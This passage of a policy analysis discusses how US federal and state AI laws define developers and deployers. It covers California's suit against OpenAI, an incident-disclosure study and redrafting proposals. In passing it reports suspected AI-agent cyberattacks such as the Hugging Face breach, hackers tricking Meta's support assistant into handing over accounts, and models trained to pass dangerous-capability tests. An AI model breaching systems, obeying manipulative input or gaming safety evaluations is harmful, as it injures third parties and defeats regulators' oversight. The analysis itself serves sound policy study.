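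The FRONTIER Act, still under discussion in autumn 2026, defines "developer" to assign safety duties, not compensation, and leaves rules for deployers and users mostly to the states. If Congress passed both this act and the AI LEAD Act, the software firm could be a "developer" that had to compensate an injured customer under the AI LEAD Act but had none of the FRONTIER Act's duties for large frontier developers.

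Ordinary negligence and product claims should survive the FRONTIER Act. The AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### California's case against OpenAI

California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the suit followed several suspected cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the breach of Hugging Face in July. California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading.

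The first allegation concerns what a company does before release, so it does not depend on how SB 53 defines deployment or a reportable incident. Complying with the act would not by itself defeat the claim.

OpenAI can still argue that its precautions were reasonable for research on hacking, which is hard to do without letting a model try to hack. The court would then have to decide how secure a test environment should be, with few established standards to guide it. The claim about public statements may be easier to judge, because a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. That claim would also be narrower, since a lab that had promised nothing about its safeguards would be much less vulnerable to it, however weak those safeguards were.

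The allegations remain unproven. Because the state brought the case, a victory would not automatically compensate Hugging Face or anyone else who suffered a loss. They would need to bring their own claims, though evidence from the state's case could help them.

### Who was involved in 1,901 incidents

Lawsuits cover only harms for which the injured person found a defendant worth suing. Allmendinger and colleagues studied a much larger set of harms, drawing 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases. They matched 1,901 of these incidents to reports that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. Two Claude models identified the provider, the deployer and the type of harm, and the researchers checked samples against a human coder's work.

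The deployer was harder to identify than the provider. The two models scored 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Existing labels can also be misleading. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, and one database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues applied the AI Act's definitions and coded Meta as both provider and deployer because it built and ran the assistant.

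Companies that only provided the AI system had already warned investors about the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. Companies that only deploy AI may rely on general warnings about faulty products, or may not think of a supplier's AI as their own risk. A few large companies dominate the data, so differences between them could also explain part of the gap.

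Disclosure was also more common for harms that could cost the company money. Companies' filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A crash victim can sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a legal claim. The study did not measure what companies paid, so it cannot show that the threat of lawsuits caused the difference.

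Many victims would have trouble finding anyone to sue. Of the 3,828 deliberate-misuse incidents in the full set, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer. Component suppliers seldom appeared in the matched data either. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted companies that had supplied a part, such as the general-purpose model inside another firm's product, they added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. Suppliers may rarely have been involved, but the databases depend on news reports, which often name the company whose product failed and not the one that supplied the model.

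## Proposals for redrafting the definitions, 2025–2026

Most existing definitions identify a responsible company by what it trained, sold or earned. Proposals since 2025 would instead look at what a system does, who could prevent a harm most cheaply, who controls the model, or which part of the production process a company carries out. Some would also let a regulator identify the companies and adjust the terms. CSIS warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look small but have often held up legislation.

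### Triggers based on what a system does

California and New York require a review when a company uses a model "extensively" in its own operations, but do not define the word. Kwon and Casper describe two possible replacements without endorsing either.

One proposal uses a functional definition, under which duties would begin when a system "performs consequential work the organization relies on", has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. In the running case, the duties would apply once the lab's research model could start training runs, even if the lab called all of the model's work research.

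The other option is a ceiling on inference compute, the total computing used to run a model after training. Running a large language model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model with a trillion active parameters, a ceiling of 10^23 operations would allow about 50 billion tokens. If 600 engineers each used a million tokens a day, a lab would reach the ceiling in 83 days. If 40 researchers each ran automated agents that used 100 million tokens a day, it would reach the ceiling in less than two weeks. A threshold based on the number of staff would rank the engineers as the heavier users.

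Kwon and Casper point out that functional tests depend on companies' own reports, which regulators cannot easily verify. A regulator can more easily check how much computing a company uses, but that amount may not track risk. A company could switch to a model with a tenth as many active parameters and get ten times as many tokens under the same computing limit. It could also use up the limit on something harmless, such as translating old manuals. A law could reduce both problems by applying whichever test the company met first and requiring it to keep logs that an inspector could compare with its reports.

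Kwon and Casper also consider triggers based on dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated deception, but companies might train their models to pass the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. The federal framework it reviewed also left "severe risk" undefined, although the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on that term. Permission to start a training run is much less vague, because it appears in a company's access settings.

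### Duties for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply

Curl and Rozenshtein call the least-cost avoider principle a "useful starting point" and suggest that who should be liable depends on the harm. Developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented facts. The law might focus on the user in cases of deliberate misuse, and might make everyone in the production chain jointly liable for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images.

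Suppose the credit system wrongly rejects self-employed people. The software firm could retrain it for $50,000, while its 40 client banks would each spend $10,000, or $400,000 in all, checking the affected applications by hand. However, the bank in the running case can detect the fault more cheaply than the firm because it already has the applications and decisions. A sensible rule would therefore make the bank monitor rejections and report problems, and make the firm repair the system.

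Legislators rarely know such costs in advance, and the costs change. If a statute placed the duty on "the least-cost avoider", the bank and the firm could each blame the other until a court decided. Legislators can avoid this by using the principle to choose a party for each harm, then naming that party, rather than the principle, in the statute. Courts can sometimes trace a harm to one stage of production. In China's AlienChat case, as Sun and colleagues describe it, a court blamed the application's developers for obscene output, rather than the underlying model's developer, because components of the application had elicited it.

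The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may be out of regulators' reach, such as an anonymous fraudster abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules for chip and cloud companies become more useful in such cases, though they are less precise because those companies know little about individual uses. They add that the likelihood of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A legislature might therefore reasonably choose a party whose prevention costs are slightly higher but that a regulator can watch.

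### Tests of actual control

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a private citizen's ballot initiative, covers a sufficiently capable AI system only if a company has "Exclusive Operational Control" over it. That means control over "model weights, training, modification, deployment configuration" and the ability to shut the system down.

If the lab fine-tunes its model on its own machines, using examples the software firm uploads, the lab keeps control. If the software firm has its own copy of the weights, it controls that copy even though it contributed only 2% as much computing as the lab. The firm would still have no duties under the initiative unless it also met the size tests. The states' current definitions don't cover a large company that bought a finished model outright, but a control test could.

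Because of the word "exclusive", the lab could easily avoid the definition by giving a sister company the only power to shut the model down. Neither company would then have all the listed kinds of control. Replacing "and" with "or" would make the definition too broad, because it would cover the cloud firm, which can shut down a model by cutting off the chips. A better test would cover anyone who, alone or with others, can both copy and change the weights, which would normally leave out the cloud firm.

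Open-source developers are concerned that nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Oldham's draft exempts a model once its weights are public under a licence that allows unrestricted use, modification and redistribution. The company must assess the risks before it publishes the weights, and volunteers who later improve the model have no duties. This spares small projects, but it also lets a large company end its continuing duties by publishing a model. The assessment before release would be the regulator's only real chance to prevent that.

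### Separate duties for each contributor

Curl and Rozenshtein's framework is meant to help legislators regulate by "the role an entity plays in the causal chain" and avoid overly broad categories. A statute drafted this way might give the five participants in the running case these duties:

| Participant | What it knows or controls | A duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | The training and the whole model | Assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
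| The cloud firm | The customer's identity and computing use | Identify and record very large customers |
| The tester | The test results | Report serious dangers to the lab, then to the regulator if the lab does nothing |
| The software firm | Its training examples and changes | Compare its version with the original |
| The bank | The applications and decisions | Monitor results and correct errors |

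Separate duties can be lighter, as in the tester's case. If a law defined a developer as anyone who substantially modifies a model, a tester that removed safeguards to study the dangers might have to meet all of the lab's obligations. Under the narrower duty, it would only have to report its findings, though it would probably need a safe harbour to do so without fear of a lawsuit.

More categories also mean more boundaries to argue about. Google would have several roles at once, and a three-person company might need a lawyer to find out which one it had. Setting a minimum size for each role and exempting people who publish tools for free would both help.

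The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested a simpler approach, in which a frontier AI statute would "aim its coverage at large AI developers rather than AI models or uses". The lab would have duties covering its whole business, including the research model, and the software firm would have none. This reduces the burden on small firms, but it fails to cover a small firm that cheaply strips out a model's safeguards. Carnegie replies that regulating large developers need not be the only way to regulate AI, and that many harmful uses are already illegal.

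### Splitting work to stay below a threshold

The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois add up the revenue of affiliated companies but do not expressly add up their computing. Suppose a group with $2 billion in revenue has one subsidiary train a model with 9×10^25 operations and another train it further with 4×10^25. The total exceeds 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but neither subsidiary has used that much computing itself. A state could argue that the parent used the full amount through its subsidiaries. A clause adding affiliates' computing together would remove the ambiguity.

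Unconnected partners need a different rule, such as one that adds up the computing used by organizations that agree to build a model together. The partners could name one member to carry out the duties, so that five universities could file one report instead of five.

Oldham's draft deals with two other kinds of avoidance. Its commission would have to consider "the cumulative effect of incremental changes", so a company could not escape review by dividing an upgrade into 30 small ones. A company meets the size requirement if it passes any two of six tests, which include raising more than $1 billion for AI development, spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and employing more than 500 AI staff. A lab with only $480 million in revenue could therefore qualify.

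Legislators could also borrow the general anti-avoidance rules in many countries' tax laws, which let officials disregard arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. Companies would object that "mainly" is vague and that honest research partnerships could look suspicious. The regulator could publish examples and give binding answers in advance, though small firms would find it harder than large ones to pay for the advice.

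### Registers and terms that officials can change

Even a perfect definition has little effect if nobody knows which companies meet it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York's registration rule and Illinois's annual statements will at least identify the large developers.

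In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 recommendations for California, Ziosi and colleagues concentrate on verification. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They defend SB 53's gradual approach, arguing that writing rules too early may lock in ineffective policies and that waiting too long leaves the public exposed.

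The state's own report the same month went much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during "model training, development, and deployment". Naming all three stages would avoid most arguments about whether internal use counts as deployment.

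It is less clear who would have to comply. In his announcement, the governor promises standards for "all AI developers", which could include the software firm. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the standards as rules for major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading is more plausible, since continuous outside testing would be a huge burden on a small firm.

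The report also recommends a new kind of disclosure, according to Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Suppose 30% of a lab's computing goes to research run by its AI systems and the state sets a cap of 20%. The lab could have employees click "approve" on half of those experiments and reclassify them as human research, cutting the reported share to 15% without changing the work. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research in a way that prevents this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company would find it harder to relabel a specific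 activity, such as an AI system choosing which training experiments to run, but the list would need frequent updates.

Outside checks would make false reports riskier if the auditors were independent. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR saying auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs. The report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Newsom has already signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations.

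Officials may also need to change the definitions, because a threshold chosen to cover a handful of models could soon cover many ordinary ones. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same article notes that a federal executive order on voluntary reviews sets no numerical threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide what counts as a frontier model.

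In 2025, California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

Companies can fairly object to giving officials more power, because a new definition could impose duties on a lab halfway through a training run. Oldham's draft would give newly covered companies 90 days to comply, require the commission to publish its tests before applying them, and let companies challenge the definition in court. Emergency changes would expire after 180 days unless the commission confirmed them. The commission would also register companies and decide each year which ones the initiative covered, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026).

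An agency can also fail to set a threshold. The vetoed SB 1047, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, provided a fallback for fine-tuned models in that case.

### What is law and what is only a proposal

Several of these remedies already exist in some form, though often in a different field or with a narrower scope.

| Remedy | Already adopted | Still only proposed |
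|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on function or inference compute | The EU's voluntary code lists new tools and more inference compute as reasons to update a report | Kwon and Casper's options for starting legal duties |
| Duties on the cheapest avoider | The EU makes providers of image generators install safeguards against abusive images | A general rule for AI harms |
| Control tests | Non-binding EU guidance treats control of weights as a possible factor when someone modifies a model | Oldham's initiative |
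| Contributor-specific duties | EU supplier agreements for high-risk systems; American licences for some chip rentals abroad | Separate duties for cloud firms and testers in state frontier-model laws |
| Registration | New York and Illinois, for large frontier developers | Oldham's register for California |
| Power to update terms | New York's regulator can write rules | Oldham's commission |
| Anti-avoidance rules | Three states add up affiliates' revenue | Adding up affiliates' computing |

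California's November recommendations have no legal force. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, but Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the proposed standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown power but did not mention the cap on AI-run research.

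### Two illustrative clauses

The following clause on compute supply is an illustration, not a quotation from any bill:

An illustrative rule on compute supply would apply to any firm that supplies a customer and its affiliates with more than 10^26 operations of computing capacity in any 12 months. The firm would have to verify who the customer is and who owns it. It would also have to report the customer's name and the amount supplied to the regulator within 14 days of passing that limit. Capacity would mean each chip's highest rated speed for 8-bit numbers, multiplied by the time the customer rents it. The firm would not have to inspect the customer's code or data.

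A customer would reach the limit by renting about 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips for a year, so many small data centres would never have to report anyone. If the lab rented 87,000 H100s for its training run, it would pass the limit within a week, so the regulator would hear about the run long before the model was finished.

The clause fails if a customer rents 1,000 H100s from each of two unconnected firms for a year. The customer's total capacity is about 1.25×10^26 operations, but neither firm has to report the customer. Legislators could make customers declare their total to every supplier, but a customer could lie. The clause also makes a supplier report a chatbot company that rents 2,000 chips for a year only to answer users' questions.

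The clause on internal deployment, also an illustration, combines a functional trigger with a compute ceiling:

> **Illustrative rule for internal deployment.** A large frontier developer must assess a frontier model's catastrophic risks before the earlier of two events: (a) the model becomes able to change live company software or start training runs without a person approving each action; or (b) the developer and its affiliates have used 10^23 operations to run the model. All versions built from the same trained model count together.

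If the lab let its research model start training runs on 10 April, it would need to finish the assessment by then, even if only two researchers used the model. If a person approved every action, the lab could delay the assessment until it neared the compute limit. This would allow early tests without an exemption for "research".

This clause might not have required an assessment before OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Part (a) would not have applied because the models were in an isolated test environment, and the unreleased model might not have reached the limit in part (b). The clause would probably cover such a case if it included Kwon and Casper's test of reduced safeguards. But researchers would then have to assess every model without safeguards before running it, even when they needed to run it to find out how dangerous it was.
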